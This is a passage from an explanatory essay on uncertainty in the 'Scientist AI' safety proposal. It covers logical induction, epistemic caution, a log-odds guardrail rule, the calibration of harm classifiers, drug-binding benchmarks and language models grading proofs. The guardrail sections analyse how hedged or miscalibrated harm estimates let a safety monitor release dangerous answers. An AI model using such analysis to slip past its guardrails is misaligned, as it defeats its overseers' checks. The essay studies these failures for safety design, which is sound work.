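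*Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) presents a more general algorithm that works like a stock market. A share in a mathematical statement is worth $1 if the statement is true, so its price serves as a probability. The traders are programs that must run in polynomial time. The algorithm sets prices so that no trader that risks a limited amount can make unlimited profits over time.

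This rule gives the sensible answer about pi. Suppose the market kept pricing "this digit is a 7" at $0.20 for more and more distant digits. A trader could sell one share for each digit and pay out on about one in ten, making an average profit of $0.10 a share indefinitely. The price therefore has to approach $0.10, provided the digits are too distant for any trader to calculate in time and show no pattern a trader could exploit.

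The prices also obey some of the usual laws of probability. *Betting on what is neither verifiable nor falsifiable* (2024) explains that the market values shares under every assignment of true or false to statements that is consistent with basic logic. As a result, the probabilities of a statement and its negation add to 1, and even a statement that nobody can prove may have a probability above zero.

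Logical induction shows that uncertainty about a determined fact can follow strict rules, but following them doesn't make the uncertainty useful. A price of $0.10 for every digit is only the base rate and has no resolution. The market does better when there is a pattern to find. For example, if a program only ever produces outputs in a certain range, the prices come to reflect this promptly, even for outputs that would take very long to compute. But these guarantees hold only in the long run, and the algorithm is far too slow to use in practice.

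### What epistemic caution promises

The Scientist AI has a different standard for unfinished reasoning. The posterior it targets already assigns a probability of 0 or 1 to any statement about a digit of pi. Epistemic caution limits how often the Predictor is confident when the posterior is uncertain.

Bengio and colleagues define it with a number ρ between 0 and 1. Write *q* for the Predictor's answer to a question and *p* for the posterior. The answer fails if

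$$q > 1-\rho/2 \quad\text{while}\quad p < 1-\rho,$$

or if

$$q < \rho/2 \quad\text{while}\quad p > \rho.$$

At ρ = 0.1, the Predictor fails if it gives a probability above 95% when the posterior is below 90%, or a probability below 5% when the posterior is above 10%.

| Predictor's answer | Posterior | Failure at ρ = 0.1? |
|---|---|---|
| 97% | 85% | Yes |
| 97% | 92% | No |
| 3% | 20% | Yes |
| 94% | 2% | No |
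| 50% | 100% | No |

The answer of 94% is badly wrong but passes because it is just under the 95% limit. It would fail at ρ = 0.2, where the limit is 90%. The full definition therefore covers every ρ between 0 and 1. A Predictor is epistemically cautious if, at each ρ, the share of users' questions on which it fails shrinks towards zero as training continues. The test compares answers with the posterior, not the truth, so a confident answer that turns out false is not a failure if it matched the posterior.

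A predictor that answers 50% to everything passes this test at every ρ, whatever the posterior is. Because ρ is less than 1, the upper limit, 1 − ρ/2, is above 50%, and the lower limit, ρ/2, is below it. No other constant answer is sure to pass. A predictor that always answered 40%, for instance, would fail at ρ = 0.9 on any statement with a posterior above 90%.

So a predictor that is guaranteed to be cautious may still be useless. The constant predictor has no resolution, and it isn't calibrated unless half of the statements are true. As Bengio and colleagues acknowledge, it also satisfies another of the paper's safety conditions, consequence-invariance, which requires a predictor's answers to stay the same when equally likely futures are swapped.

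### The further requirement of convergence

To count as accurate under the paper's definition, a Predictor must be cautious, but it must also approach the posterior and account for what users mean by the statements they give it. A constant predictor cannot be the final result of training, because only the posterior brings the training penalty to zero.

The argument that a Scientist AI will be cautious depends on this convergence. The paper assumes that, as training goes on, the permitted gap between answer and posterior shrinks to zero, and so does the share of users' questions where the gap is larger than permitted. Caution follows because, at ρ = 0.1, every failure involves a gap of more than 0.05, and gaps that large become rare. But the paper doesn't prove the convergence assumption or estimate how much computing a given level of accuracy would take.

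The results on single-pass networks make the assumption harder to satisfy, but they don't contradict it, because the theorems concern inputs of unlimited length and the paper limits the length of questions. Training a network of fixed size for longer can't give it more sequential steps, so approaching the posterior on questions that need many steps may require larger networks or longer chains from the Explainer. Some questions could require more computation than is feasible.

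Too little computing can also produce an overconfident answer instead of a hedged one. In their 2025 paper, Bengio and colleagues compare the search for good theories to looking for every mountain in the world with only an altimeter. A system can miss a whole mountain and have no sign that it is there. Similarly, a Predictor could miss theory B in the earlier drug example and be too confident that the drug works. According to the 2026 paper, some questions may remain on which the Predictor is overconfident after any finite amount of training.

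The 2025 paper proposes putting confidence intervals around the Predictor's answers to allow for such errors. These intervals would need a reliable estimate of how far each answer is from the posterior. The 2026 paper leaves that estimate to future work and suggests building an explicit estimator of the Predictor's error to judge the risks of deployment.

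## Guardrail rules applied to uncertain harm estimates

Before the scaffold releases an answer, the Scientist AI's guardrail uses the Predictor to estimate how likely the release is to cause a specified harm. The likelihood depends partly on what a stranger will do with the information, so the estimate may be less certain than the answer itself. The rule that turns the estimate into a decision determines whether this uncertainty lets dangerous answers through or blocks harmless ones.

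### The log-odds rule

The 2026 paper by Bengio and colleagues defines the rule in terms of odds. An event with probability *p* has odds of *p*/(1 − *p*), and its log-odds are the natural logarithm of that number. The rule has five steps:

1. The designers describe a harmful event in ordinary language, such as a mass poisoning.
2. The scaffold puts the user's question to the Predictor and gets a probability.
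3. The Predictor estimates $p_1$, the probability of the harm if the scaffold releases that number.
4. The Predictor estimates $p_0$, the probability of the harm if the scaffold withholds it.
5. The scaffold compares the two estimates and returns the symbol "noprediction" if the difference in log-odds is at least a chosen threshold, α:

$$\ln\frac{p_1}{1-p_1}-\ln\frac{p_0}{1-p_0}\;\ge\;\alpha.$$

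A negative difference counts as zero, so an answer that makes the harm less likely passes whenever α is above zero. Both estimates treat the release as an action, so the rule depends only on what the release would cause. If a system usually releases only harmless answers, the release itself would be evidence that the answer was harmless, but the estimates exclude that evidence.

LawZero illustrates the rule with a user who asks whether a procedure would produce a deadly toxin. The Predictor gives the procedure a 55% chance of working, and the guardrail estimates a 30% chance that releasing this number would cause harm. LawZero considers that risk much too high, so the guardrail withholds the number. Even a hedged answer can be dangerous, because a 55% chance of success may be enough to persuade a poisoner to try the procedure.

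The rule also depends on how likely the harm would be if the scaffold released nothing, which is missing from the example. At α = 0.5, the scaffold would withhold the answer only if that probability were below about 21%.

### A sharp estimate and a hedged one

These figures are hypothetical, and the arithmetic is not from LawZero's publications. Suppose α is 0.5, so the scaffold withholds any answer that multiplies the odds of harm by 1.65 or more. A sharp predictor estimates a 0.3% chance of harm if the answer is released and 0.1% if it is withheld. A second predictor, with too little computation, estimates 20% and 19%. The last column shows the result under an absolute limit instead, where the scaffold may choose only an option with less than a 1% chance of harm.

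| Predictor | Harm with release | Harm without release | Difference in log-odds | Log-odds rule | Absolute limit of 1% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sharp | 0.3% | 0.1% | 1.10 | Withhold | Either option passes |
| Short of computation | 20% | 19% | 0.06 | Release | Neither option passes |

If both predictors judge the same answer and the sharp one is right, the log-odds rule lets the second predictor's scaffold release an answer that triples the odds of harm. Under the absolute limit, the second predictor's uncertainty makes the system less useful instead, because the limit rules out even silence and in practice the system would probably answer nothing.

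In their 2025 paper, Bengio and colleagues proposed an absolute rule that blocks an action when the estimated probability of harm crosses a limit, or when harm is plausible under any reasonable reading of the safety goals. But some harms are likely whatever the system does. For example, the probability of a serious cyberattack somewhere in the world this year is far above 1% before anyone asks a question, so an absolute limit on that event would block every answer. The 2026 rule avoids this by counting only what the release adds to the probability of harm.

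The scaffold could also subtract the probabilities. The cost-loss reasoning used for drug tests supports this, because the expected damage from releasing an answer is the rise in probability multiplied by the size of the loss. The second predictor's answer then looks worse, because it adds one percentage point of risk while the sharp predictor's adds 0.2. With a limit of half a point, the scaffold would release the sharp predictor's answer and withhold the other. A log-odds limit is better at catching a rare harm that becomes several times more likely, but it allows large rises in probability when the starting estimate is high. At α = 0.5, an estimate that starts at 0.1% can rise by 0.065 percentage points before the scaffold withholds the answer, while one that starts at 19% can rise by almost nine.

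### Errors that cancel and errors that don't

Overstating the odds of harm by the same factor in both estimates doesn't change the result of the log-odds rule. If a predictor overstates them tenfold, the sharp figures become 2.9% and 1.0%, but their log-odds still differ by 1.10, so the scaffold still withholds the answer. An absolute limit of 1%, which allowed the release before, would now block it.

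Hedging towards 50% does much more damage. Suppose a predictor mixes its sharp figures with an uninformed guess of 50%, giving the guess a weight of 1%. Its estimates become 0.80% and 0.60%, the difference falls from 1.10 to 0.29, and the scaffold releases the answer. With a 10% weight, the difference falls to 0.04. At that weight, the gap between the probabilities themselves only falls from 0.20 percentage points to 0.18.

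By contrast, uncertainty about the effect of releasing an answer makes the guardrail stricter. Suppose a chemist asks about a solvent, and the harm has a 0.1% chance of happening even without an answer. The Predictor assigns a 1% chance that this answer is the missing piece of a weapon, in which case releasing it would raise the chance of harm to 30%. The estimate with release is then about 0.4%, the difference is 1.39, and the chemist gets no answer. This matches the expectation in the 2026 paper that a possible dangerous reading of a question tightens the guardrail by raising the estimated harm from releasing an answer.

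The effect of uncertainty depends on whether it enters both estimates or only one. The paper does not always distinguish these cases. According to one appendix, training should start with answers near 50%, because a dangerous miss would require a harm estimate below some small limit. That is true under an absolute limit, but under the log-odds rule, a Predictor that puts the harm at 50% in both cases produces a difference of zero, so the scaffold releases everything.

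A Predictor that also answered 50% to the user's question would not help a poisoner. The danger comes from a Predictor that is good at chemistry but poor at forecasting what people do with it. A similar problem arises when a guardrail is used with another company's agent, because the agent can be highly capable even if the guardrail estimates harm poorly.

The paper's safety theorem doesn't settle this, because it covers only Predictors whose errors line up to cause a specified harm, not uncoordinated mistakes caused by too little data or computation. In one illustration, a mental-health chatbot harms its users only if the guardrail wrongly approves 10,000 critical messages. If each error had a 1% chance and all were independent, the probability of approving all of them would be $10^{-20000}$. Bengio and colleagues say the theorem itself doesn't assume independence. A shortage of computation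 could easily make the errors dependent, since the same hedging could affect thousands of harm estimates at once.

### Margins for error

The paper proposes that the scaffold should allow for inaccurate estimates by leaving a margin as wide as the Predictor's likely error, and that in safety-critical uses it should abstain when uncertainty is large.

A margin for error fixes the second predictor's mistake. If each of its estimates could be off by five percentage points, a cautious scaffold would compare the highest plausible probability of harm if the answer is released, 25%, with the lowest if it is withheld, 14%. The difference in log-odds is 0.72, so the scaffold would withhold the answer.

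But the same margin would block nearly everything else. When the estimated chance of harm without release is below 5%, its lowest plausible value is zero, which makes the difference in log-odds enormous. For example, a harmless answer might have a 0.1% chance of harm whether or not the scaffold releases it. At α = 0.5, a scaffold that allows for the worst case can release that answer only if each estimate is accurate to within about 0.025 percentage points, or one in 4,000.

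That may be too pessimistic. The same Predictor makes both estimates for nearly identical situations, so their errors may largely cancel when one estimate is subtracted from the other. A margin for the difference could then be much narrower than the two separate margins combined, but developers would have to measure how the errors are correlated to set it. The error estimator that the paper proposes as future work could also let the threshold adapt to each decision.

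Repeated answers make the accuracy requirement stricter. Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that many releases, each acceptable alone, could add up to a large risk. If ten answers each added 0.4 to the log-odds, all would pass at α = 0.5, but together they would raise a 0.1% chance of harm to about 5%. The paper suggests dividing a total risk budget among the releases. A budget of 0.5 shared equally among 1,000 answers lets each add 0.0005 to the log-odds, which would raise a 0.1% chance of harm by about one in two million. A Predictor would have to be extremely accurate to detect so small a change.

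### How well calibrated harm classifiers are

The closest evidence on accuracy comes from other systems that judge whether text is harmful. *Safety-Flag* (Hu, 2026) tested six general-purpose language models and four dedicated guard models on the same items from seven safety benchmarks. One general-purpose model flagged 85% of the harmless items, and another missed 54% of the harmful ones. All six general-purpose models were overconfident, but adjusting one number per model cut their calibration error by a factor of 2.8 to 6.0 without changing any decision. The dedicated guards were better calibrated and raised fewer false alarms, but several missed more harmful content of kinds they were not designed to cover.

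About half of Hu's items are harmful, but a deployed guardrail might receive only one harmful request in a thousand. OpenAI's GPT-5.4 mini, which Hu tested for reference, flagged 9.7% of harmless items and missed 19.4% of harmful ones. At those rates, a million requests containing 1,000 harmful ones would produce 806 correct flags and about 97,000 false alarms. Real traffic would probably produce fewer false alarms, because some of the benchmarks deliberately include harmless requests that look dangerous.

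The change in base rate also makes the scores miscalibrated. If each kind of item, harmful or harmless, looks the same in both settings, a score of 90% that was correct on Hu's balanced items should fall to about 0.9% when one request in a thousand is harmful. An absolute limit of 1% doesn't work without this correction. The log-odds rule needs no correction if the shift affects both of its estimates equally.

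Strong classifiers don't always give reliable probabilities. *Safety Reconstructed* (2026) compares guard models by the average gap between their stated confidence and actual accuracy. LLaDA-Guard had the smallest gap, at 0.0875, or nearly nine percentage points. Qwen3Guard was among the best at separating safe from unsafe text, but its confidence was less reliable than LLaDA-Guard's, and it made many more errors with over 90% confidence. These gaps are averaged over all items and could be much smaller among low probabilities, so they don't show how LLaDA-Guard would perform at probabilities near 0.1%.

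Training a guardrail to estimate probabilities can make its estimates much better calibrated. Huang, Yao and colleagues (2026) built one called *ProbGuard*, which reads the first few steps of a language model's response and estimates the chance that the full response will be unsafe. To get a training target for each estimate, they let the model finish the response 16 times and had a second model judge the results. In one test, on responses from Qwen3-8B, ProbGuard's calibration error was 0.025, compared with 0.098 for the strongest rival. Across all the tests, its average calibration error was 72% lower than the best alternative's.

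Sixteen samples are too few to test the probabilities that matter most here, because the measured risk can only change in steps of 6.25 percentage points. A response with a 0.3% chance of turning out unsafe would produce 16 safe completions about 95% of the time, the same result as a response with no risk. Thousands of samples could distinguish 0.3% from 0.1%, so more computation would directly improve the guardrail in this case.

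All three studies measure whether text is unsafe by some standard. The log-odds rule depends on how much a release changes the chance of real-world harm, which is harder to check. The scaffold either releases an answer or withholds it, so no one can observe both outcomes. A randomised trial would need roughly 8,000 cases in each group to have a good chance of detecting a rise in the harm rate from 0.1% to 0.3%, and it would be unethical for serious harms. There seem to be no public measurements of harm estimates at such low base rates.

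### When withholding is itself risky

Abstaining under uncertainty is safe only if withholding the answer is itself safe, an assumption Bengio and colleagues state openly. Where withholding carries its own risk, they say, the threshold needs separate analysis, and a guardrail for an agent needs a cautious default action.

The basic rule can handle some of these cases. Suppose a doctor asks whether an antidote is safe for a poisoned patient. The Predictor estimates a 4% chance that the patient dies if the doctor gets the answer and a 6% chance if not, so the scaffold releases it. With a margin of three percentage points on each estimate, the scaffold instead compares 7% with 3%, a difference of 0.89 in log-odds, and withholds an answer that would make death less likely by its best estimate. A policy of abstaining whenever uncertainty is large could do the same.

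*No Perfect Guardrail & No Perfect Guard* (2026) proves that if no algorithm can decide whether an output breaks a policy, a guard that blocks every forbidden output must also block infinitely many permitted ones. According to the paper, blocking these permitted outputs can create risks too. Like the hardness results for inference, the proof doesn't show how often this problem affects ordinary questions.

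Developers can reduce the trade-off by giving the scaffold more than two options. Bengio and colleagues (2025) suggest that a rejected action could trigger a simpler AI that is guaranteed to stay within narrower bounds. That would suit a self-driving car, which must keep deciding how to steer. *SAGE* (2026) proposes a guardrail that can also give a limited answer, redirect the user or send the case for internal review.

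Human review helps most when the guardrail's confidence shows which of its judgments are doubtful. Hu found that setting aside the least confident decisions lowered the error rate on the rest for every model tested, but the size of the reduction depended on how well a model's confidence separated its errors from its correct decisions.

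## Benchmarks and laboratory screens for drug binding

Chemists can check a prediction about drug binding by making the molecule and testing it, and they have done this for thousands of compounds. Their results show what people can do with uncertain predictions and how much a longer calculation reduces the uncertainty.

Chemists want to know whether a molecule binds to a protein and, if so, how strongly. They often give the strength, or affinity, as the concentration that blocks half of the protein's activity, so a lower concentration means a more potent compound. Simulations express affinity as an energy in kilocalories per mole (kcal/mol). At room temperature, an error of 1.4 kcal/mol makes the predicted concentration wrong by a factor of ten, and an error of 0.7 by a factor of about three.

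### Docking, learned predictors and simulation

Docking is the method that takes the least computation. A program tries the molecule in many positions in a fixed structure of the protein and scores each position with a simple formula for how well the two fit together. The scores let chemists rank millions of compounds, but they are neither probabilities nor reliable estimates of affinity.

Learned predictors replace the formula with a neural network trained on past measurements. Co-folding models take the protein's sequence and the molecule's chemical structure and predict the shape the two form together. *Boltz-2* (Passaro, Corso and colleagues, 2025) adds a module that uses the predicted shape to estimate both the likelihood that the molecule binds and its affinity.

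Free-energy perturbation simulates the moving atoms of the protein, the molecule and the surrounding water. It gradually makes the molecule disappear or changes it into another, once inside the protein and once in water alone, and adds up the energy each small change takes. The difference between the two totals shows how strongly the molecule binds if it was made to disappear, or how much more strongly one molecule binds than the other if it was changed.

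Methods for predicting drug binding differ enormously in computing time. *Nesso-1* (Shenoy, Errington and colleagues, 2026) reports that one compound takes about 20 seconds with Boltz-2 and 6 to 12 hours with free-energy methods, both on a graphics processor (GPU). The paper's own co-folding model, also called Nesso-1, takes about one second. Docking is about 10,000 times faster than co-folding, according to *Large-scale prospective evaluation of co-folding across hundreds of Mac1–ligand complexes* (Kim, Correy and colleagues, 2026).

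| Method | Time per compound | Accuracy in one test | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Docking | About 10,000 times less than co-folding | Correlation of 0.23 with measured potency | A score for ranking |
| Boltz-2 | About 20 seconds | Correlation of 0.60; average error of 1.6 kcal/mol, or 0.7 after correction | A binding likelihood and an affinity |
| Free-energy perturbation | 6 to 12 GPU hours | Correlation of 0.95; average error of 0.42 kcal/mol after correction | An affinity |

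A correlation of 1 means predictions and measurements lie on a straight line, and 0 means they have no linear relation. The first two rows come from Kim and colleagues' tests on Mac1, a coronavirus protein. The last row comes from Passaro and colleagues' tests on TYK2, a human protein. Their simulation method does very well on TYK2, so the table probably exaggerates the advantage of simulation.

### Boltz-2 and its successors on benchmarks

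Most published accuracy figures are retrospective, meaning that researchers already had the measurements when they ran the predictor. On four well-studied proteins, Boltz-2's predictions had an average correlation of 0.66 with measured affinity, approaching the accuracy of free-energy simulation with less than a thousandth of the computation. On a benchmark built from large laboratory screens, the top 0.5% of its ranking contained 18.4 times as many active compounds as a random selection of the same size. If 1% of a library were active, about 18% of the top picks would be active.

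The same paper also reports weaker results on eight sets of measurements that the developers had not seen, from the drug company Recursion. The correlation was above 0.55 for three sets and poor for the other five.

Passaro and colleagues describe one of their tests as prospective. They used Boltz-2 to search two commercial libraries, about 525,000 compounds in total, for molecules that bind to TYK2. They then ran free-energy simulations on the top ten compounds from each library and on ten chosen at random. The simulations predicted that 18 of the 20 selected compounds would bind and that none of the random ones would. This is good evidence that a predictor that needs little computation can anticipate the results of one that needs much more, but nobody tested the 20 compounds in a laboratory.

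Newer systems do better on the public benchmarks. Nesso-1 outperforms Boltz-2, and Isomorphic Labs (2026) claims that its closed model, IsoDDE, can beat free-energy methods. But Shenoy and colleagues warn that these benchmarks closely resemble the public training data. They found that training Nesso-1 for longer raised its benchmark scores but made it significantly worse on harder tests. Isomorphic Labs' claim rests on the same benchmarks, so it is weak evidence of how well IsoDDE works on new proteins.

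### Proteins unlike the training data

A drug project often starts with a protein that few people have studied. In *MIRAGE*, Yazdani-Jahromi, Padhi and Garibay (2026) grouped test proteins by how many structures from the same protein family were in a public database. The correlation between Nesso-1's predictions and measured affinity rose from about 0.1 for families with the fewest structures to about 0.5 for those with the most.

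For families with five or fewer known structures, a much simpler statistical model had higher correlations than both co-folding models. It used only the features of the molecule and the protein's overall composition, and its training data excluded the family being tested. Its correlation was 0.41, compared with 0.32 for Nesso-1 on the same compounds. In the comparison with Boltz-2, the simple model's correlation was 0.51 and Boltz-2's was 0.31, but this covered only 189 compounds and the difference could be due to chance. The number of known structures also only approximates what the co-folding models saw in training, and rare families may be harder for other reasons.

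The same study used a newly released set of 643 compounds tested against one viral protein. Ranking them by molecular weight alone gave a rank correlation of 0.47 with the measurements. Nesso-1 achieved 0.49 and Boltz-2 0.40. Shenoy and colleagues, whose Nesso-1 model ranked first, concede that its lead over molecular weight is small.

*Benchmarking open-source tools for in silico antiviral drug discovery* (2026) reviews re-tests by other groups, including two of Boltz-2. In the first, Boltz-2 separated active from inactive compounds better than docking did, but its predictions hardly changed when researchers altered the amino acids in the binding site. If the model had learned the physics of binding, its predictions should have changed. The second group tested it on molecular glues, small molecules that hold two proteins together. For four of the six protein targets, its predictions had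 either no correlation or a negative correlation with the measurements, and a free-energy method did better.

Kim and colleagues found a more favourable case. Their Mac1 compounds were new, but the models had trained on structures of the same protein with other molecules attached. Boltz-2 ranked 202 of these compounds much better than docking did, but it overestimated the potency of most of them, with an average error of 1.6 kcal/mol. Predicting the average potency for every compound would have given an error of only 0.93. A straight-line correction reduced Boltz-2's error to 0.7, but Kim and colleagues fitted it to the same measurements they were predicting. A chemist starting on a new protein would have to make and test some compounds before fitting such a correction.

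### Hit rates in the laboratory

In a prospective screen, researchers choose compounds by their predicted scores, then make or buy them and test them. The hit rate is the share of tested compounds that are active.

Most screens test only the highest-ranked compounds, so they can't show whether a lower score means a lower chance of success. Lyu and colleagues tested this in *Ultra-large library docking for discovering new chemotypes* (2019) by docking 138 million compounds to the D4 dopamine receptor, a protein in the brain. According to Practical Fragments (2019), a blog about drug discovery, they sorted the compounds into a dozen groups by score and tested 444 chosen at random across the groups. The hit rate was 22–26% in the top groups, 12% in the middle and zero at the bottom.

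From this curve, Lyu and colleagues estimated that the library contained 453,000 compounds that bind to the receptor, or about one in 300. A chemist testing compounds from the top groups would find a binder after about four tests, on average. No compound is close to certain to bind based on its docking score, but docking cuts the number of tests needed for each success by a factor of about 70.

Hit rates vary widely in later screens. In *Library docking for Cannabinoid-2 Receptor ligands*, hit rates again rose with the docking score. *Ultrahigh-Throughput Virtual Screening Strategies against PPI Targets* gives 1–40% as the typical range, and its own screens ranged from zero to 50% depending on the library and the binding site. In *CACHE Challenge #1*, a team in a public drug-finding competition reports a hit rate of about 3.4%. *Accurate prediction of protein–ligand interactions by combining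 physical energy functions*, which uses a learned method, reports that 23 of 63 newly made compounds strongly inhibited the enzyme autotaxin.

Kim and colleagues asked whether co-folding could improve on docking, using compounds that earlier teams had chosen by docking and then tested. Each percentage below is the chance that a method ranks a random active compound above a random inactive one, so 50% is no better than guessing. For AlphaFold 3, another co-folding model, the ranking uses the model's confidence in the predicted shape.

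| Protein | Compounds tested | Active | Docking | Boltz-2 | AlphaFold 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sigma-2 receptor | 506 | 201 | 78.8% | 83.8% | 56.1% |
| D4 dopamine receptor | 541 | 205 | About 71% | About 71% | 46.4% |
| AmpC, a bacterial enzyme | 1,293 | 247 | 76.5% | 68.1% | 60.5% |

Boltz-2 beat docking on one protein, matched it on another and did worse on the third, despite needing far more computation. The comparison somewhat favours docking, because docking had picked most of the compounds, although the earlier teams had deliberately included some with poor docking scores. For both methods, the hit rate levelled off at 40–50% among the highest-ranked compounds.

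A hit rate also depends on what counts as binding. *Iterative computational design and crystallographic screening identifies potent inhibitors* reports three tests of the same 78 molecules against the protein Mac1. Crystal structures showed 28% of them bound, a competition assay detected 14%, and a test of whether the molecules stabilized the protein against heat detected 38%. Unless a question names the test, the probability that a compound "binds" can therefore vary by a factor of more than two.

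### Turning a score into a probability

Lyu and colleagues' curve checks the docking program and also lets a chemist convert a score into a probability by looking up the hit rate for compounds with similar scores. The curve applies only to that protein and assay, and producing it took hundreds of tests.

Boltz-2 returns a binding probability between 0 and 1, but chemists shouldn't read it as a hit rate. Its developers balanced binders against non-binders in the training data, whereas non-binders vastly outnumber binders in a real library. They also trained it with focal loss, a penalty that gives less weight to easy examples. Unlike the Brier score, focal loss is not generally lowest when a model gives the true probability. *On the Selectivity of Generative Models in Structure-Based Drug Design* (2026) notes that Boltz-2's binding probabilities are not calibrated across proteins, and uses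 them only to rank compounds.

Correcting predicted values is easier than improving their ranking, as Zhu and Ebert found for weather forecasts. Kim and colleagues' results for AmpC are an example. They had no exact potencies for the inactive compounds, so they assigned random weak ones. Boltz-2's average error was then 3.29 kcal/mol, compared with 1.07 for giving every compound the average potency. A straight-line correction reduced Boltz-2's error to 1.04, hardly better than using the average. The ranking was still better than chance, so the model could help a chemist choose compounds to test even though its potency estimates were almost worthless.

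Some developers now add uncertainty estimates to their models' predictions. Rossi, Pederson and colleagues (2026), in *TerraBind*, describe a closed model from Terray Therapeutics whose predictions succeed more often when its stated uncertainty is lower. They call the estimates well calibrated, but this result shows only that they are informative. *Trustworthy Protein-Ligand Binding Affinity Prediction via Reliability-Aware Multi-Engine Fusion* (2026) reports that keeping only the most confident predictions cut the average error by up to 25.7%. There seems to be no published test of whether compounds given a 20% chance of binding to an unfamiliar protein by a co-folding model bind 20% of the time.

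Stated uncertainty can be useful even without that test. Rossi and colleagues simulated a drug project in which the model had to choose several compounds at a time. If it always chooses those with the highest predicted affinity, the predictions may all be wrong for the same reason. Spreading the choices across predictions likely to be wrong in different ways improved affinity six times as much as always choosing the highest.

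### Missing measurements or missing simulation?

A learned predictor relies on patterns in past measurements instead of calculating the physics of binding. Developers can therefore reduce its uncertainty by collecting more data or running more simulations. No study appears to have measured how much each contributes, but several experiments change only one.

The evidence for missing data is fairly direct. *Adapting Boltz-2 with limited experimental activity data improves early enrichment* (2026) found that further training of Boltz-2's binding module on a limited set of measurements improved the top of its ranking. Both versions used the same predicted shapes, so the extra data must account for the improvement.

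Yazdani-Jahromi and colleagues instead changed the input to Boltz-2. They ran it on 50 proteins from families with only one known structure, first with just the protein's own sequence and then with the sequences of its evolutionary relatives added. The share of molecules it placed correctly in the protein rose from 2% to 46%. For proteins from well-known families, the share stayed at 66%. Much of the apparent difficulty came from information the model had not received, although the experiment measured the molecules' position and not their binding affinity.

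A free-energy method found a pattern in the molecular glues that Boltz-2 missed, which is evidence that simulation can supply some of what Boltz-2 lacks. But simulation has errors that a longer run can't remove, because its results depend on the protein's starting structure and the settings a specialist chooses. Passaro and colleagues note that free-energy methods do poorly on some types of protein unless someone specially prepares the inputs. If the starting structure is wrong, the project needs a better one, which usually means another experiment.

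A rough calculation shows how much simulation could help with a shortlist. Suppose a project needs a certain potency, and a predictor estimates that a compound binds 0.5 kcal/mol more strongly than required. Assume errors follow a bell curve and nothing else is known about the compound. With an average error of 0.7 kcal/mol, as for Boltz-2 on Mac1 after correction, the compound has a 72% chance of being potent enough. With an average error of 0.42 kcal/mol, as for simulation on TYK2, the chance is 83%. If the predicted potency is exactly what the project requires, the chance is 50% with either method.

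The simulation figure also applies only after a constant error is corrected. Before correction, the TYK2 simulations were off by a further 0.92 kcal/mol on average, in the same direction for every compound. This doesn't affect the ranking, but it matters when a compound has to reach a fixed potency.

Simulating a shortlist is still affordable. Simulating 100 compounds takes 600 to 1,200 GPU hours, while simulating all 460,160 compounds in the larger of the two TYK2 libraries would take at least 2.7 million. At an assumed price of $2 per GPU hour, each simulation would cost $12 to $24, far less than the $1,000 test in the earlier hypothetical drug screen. A simulation would be worth the money whenever it had a reasonable chance of changing which compounds the laboratory tests.

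A short program, such as the Scientist AI's scaffold, can do all of this without an agent by docking a library, passing the best compounds to a learned predictor and simulating the best of those, always in that order.

### From a library to a single compound

Uncertain predictions work well for ranking a library, where each mistake wastes only one test. They help less when a project can make only one compound, perhaps because the synthesis takes months. If the work costs nearly half of what a success is worth, a compound is worth making only if its chance of being active is at least about 50%, which is close to the actual chance for a top-ranked compound. A longer simulation is most valuable when the decision is this close. By the time a company chooses a drug for clinical trials, chemists have measured how strongly it binds. The remaining doubt is mostly about its effects in patients, which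 none of these methods predicts.

Off-target effects are harder to predict. A drug that blocks its intended protein may also block a related one and cause side effects, so chemists look for molecules that bind the intended protein much more strongly. Shenoy and colleagues compared Nesso-1's predictions of this difference in binding strength with measurements for two drug targets. The predictions were reasonably good for one target. The correlation was modest and the errors were large for the other, where both the target and the off-target protein were much less like the training data.

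A predicted difference includes the errors of both predictions. Suppose a model predicts that a compound binds its target 100 times more strongly than an off-target protein. If each prediction has an average error of 0.7 kcal/mol and the errors are independent, the 95% range for the true ratio of binding strengths runs from less than 2 to about 6,000. The range would be narrower if the errors partly cancelled, as they might in the guardrail's two estimates of harm.

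Rankings don't solve this problem. *On the Selectivity of Generative Models in Structure-Based Drug Design* counts a compound as selective if it ranks in the top 60% for the target and the bottom 40% for the off-target protein. This is a reasonable way to compare molecule-design methods, but if every compound in the set binds the off-target protein dangerously well, so do the ones counted as selective.

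Low probabilities can also be falsely reassuring. If a drug has a 2% chance of binding each of 50 proteins that could cause side effects, and the chances are independent, it has a 64% chance of binding at least one. Predictions can help chemists decide which proteins to test first, but they still have to run the assays to clear the drug.

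## Tests of judging whether a proof is valid

Whether a mathematical proof is valid depends only on the axioms, the definitions and the lines of the proof, all of which the person asking already has. The answer involves no chance or experiment, whereas whether a drug binds to a protein depends partly on facts nobody has measured. The claim that a proof is valid is what Bengio and colleagues call deducible, like a claim about a distant digit of pi, so a predictor that gives it a probability of 0.7 hasn't finished the reasoning.

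Published proofs skip steps that an expert could fill in, and two experts can disagree about whether a gap is an error. A flawed proof can also have a true conclusion, so a predictor might sensibly give a probability of 0.3 that the proof is valid and 0.95 that the theorem is true.

### How doubt adds up over a long proof

A proof is valid only if every step is. Suppose that a judge is 99% sure of each step in a proof of 100 steps, or 99.9% sure, and that the steps are independent. These are illustrative figures, not measurements. The chance that the whole proof is valid is then

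$$0.99^{100} \approx 0.37 \qquad\text{or}\qquad 0.999^{100} \approx 0.90.$$

If a judge is 99% sure of each step in a 100-step proof, and errors are independent, the chance that every step is correct is about 37%, so the judge should think the proof is probably wrong. At 99.9% per step the proof is probably right, but the chance falls back to about 37% if the proof is ten times as long.

Errors in the steps of a real proof are not independent. Twenty steps may rest on the same lemma, and a judge who has misunderstood a definition may misjudge every step that uses it. Overlapping doubts like these lower the proof's chance of being valid by less than separate doubts would. Suppose each of 100 steps is 99% likely to be right. If a single possible misunderstanding accounts for all the doubt, the proof has a 99% chance of being valid. If exactly one step is wrong and each is equally likely to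 be the wrong one, the proof is certainly invalid. The same step probabilities are therefore compatible with any chance from 0 to 99% that the proof is valid, so a judge also needs some idea of how the errors are related. Mathematicians get part of this by testing the conclusion on special cases where they already know the answer, which checks many steps at once.

### Language models as graders

*The Open Proof Corpus* (2025) tested how well language models can tell correct proofs from incorrect ones. The test set contained 292 proofs written by language models, and human judges had marked each one correct or incorrect. On average, 36% were correct. OpenAI's GPT-5 matched the human verdict on 89.3% of the proofs with one attempt at each, and on 90.8% by majority vote over several attempts. The human baseline was 90.4%.

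GPT-5's single attempt and the human baseline differ by about three proofs, which is too few to rank them. A grader that rejected every proof would have scored 64%. People assigned the reference grades, so some of GPT-5's roughly 31 apparent mistakes may be errors in those grades.

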